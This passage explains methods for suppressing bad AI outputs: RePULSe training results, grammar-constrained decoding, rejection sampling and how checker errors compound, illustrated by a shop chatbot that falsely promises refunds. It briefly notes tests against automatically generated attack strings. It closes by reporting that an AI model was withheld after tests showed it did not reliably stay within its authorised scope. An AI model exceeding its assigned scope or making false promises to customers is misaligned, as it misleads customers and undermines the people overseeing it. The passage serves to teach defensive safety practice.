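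In experiments with longer outputs, Zhao and colleagues trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. They counted an output as bad if its reward fell below a low threshold, and they compared methods on the frequency of bad outputs and the average reward after subtracting the KL penalty. RePULSe achieved better combinations of the two than the other methods did for the larger model, and for the smaller model where bad outputs were rare. There was still a trade-off among RePULSe's best settings, since those with fewer bad outputs had a lower average reward after the penalty.

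The search takes computing time. Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples to make the comparison fair, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. This did little harm when training was nearly complete. With weaker KL penalties, the models were still improving, and standard methods with twice as many updates did much better than RePULSe.

RePULSe also appeared to make the models harder to attack with automatically generated strings of text, though this test had only ten prompts. The models were small, and Zhao and colleagues expect bad outputs to be harder to find when they are already rare at the start. They also acknowledge that someone could steal or misuse a capable model trained to produce bad outputs.

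The search finds outputs that the reward model scores badly, which may not be the ones people would object to. If the reward model wrongly gives the false promise +3, the promise's share of the search distribution at $\kappa$ = 1 falls to 0.17%, below its original 1%. RePULSe would then act mostly on the two refusals, while the other part of the objective made the false promise more common. Even with an accurate reward model, the method lowers probabilities but does not bring any of them to zero.

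### Excluding outputs during generation

Software that controls generation can make the probability of a forbidden text exactly zero, whatever probability the model assigns to it. One way is to write a grammar, a set of formal rules for what the output may look like. At each step, the software finds the tokens that could still lead to a permitted text, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest.

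A grammar by itself guarantees only the form of an output. Suppose the shop requires the chatbot to fill in a field called "refund" with "yes" or "no". The output will always be one of the two, but it may be the wrong one. To prevent a false promise of a refund in this field, the software has to look up the purchase date and remove "yes" from the grammar after day 30. The chatbot will then answer "no" even if the model gives "yes" a probability of 99.99%. If the chatbot also writes a free-text message to the customer, that message could still promise a refund, unless the shop restricts it to approved sentences.

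Removing tokens one at a time can also change how often the model gives each permitted answer. Suppose the chatbot starts half its replies with "No, it's too late" and half with "I". Of the replies that start with "I", 99% make the false promise and 1% say "I'm sorry, our limit is 30 days". If the software blocks the false promise only when it comes up, every reply that starts with "I" becomes the apology, so the apology rises from about 1% of permitted replies to 50%. This is harmless for an apology, but if the only permitted continuation is strange or incoherent, the software will force the model to produce it.

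Rejection sampling avoids this distortion. The software has the model write complete replies until a checker accepts one. If the checker is always right, the accepted replies have the same relative probabilities as before. This takes more computation. When 1% of replies are false promises, the software needs 1.01 attempts on average, but if a customer's wording raises their share to 90%, it needs ten. At that rate, there is a 0.9²⁰ = 12% chance that 20 attempts all fail, so the software needs a fixed reply to fall back on, such as "Please ask at the till."

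Errors in the checker matter more when good replies are rare. Suppose the checker accepts every correct reply but also 1% of false promises. If 1% of the model's replies are false promises, about one in 10,000 of the replies that customers see is a false promise. If 90% are, the checker accepts a correct reply in 10% of attempts and a false promise in 0.9%, so about 8% (0.9/10.9) of the replies that customers see are false promises. Each rejected reply leads to another attempt, which may produce a false promise that the checker misses.

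Both methods therefore give certainty only for properties that a checker judges correctly. A program can check a purchase date against a 30-day limit without error, as long as the recorded date and the written policy are right and every reply goes through the program. Deciding whether a message implies a promise takes interpretation, so the checker will usually be another trained model, and the guarantee then depends on that model's error rate.

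Many AI systems now also take actions, such as sending payments or running code, which software can sometimes check more easily than text. If the shop's payment system blocks refunds after day 30, the chatbot cannot pay one out, whatever it tells the customer. It is much harder to write a complete rule for whether an agent with many tools has stayed within its assigned task, so developers also have to test how the agent behaves.

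In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests of this kind showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Like "No Solution Found" in the procedure of Chittepu and colleagues, the decision kept a model that had failed its test from the public. The model's training involved more than human preferences, so the case is evidence that developers need to test a model however they trained it, not evidence of a defect in RLHF alone.
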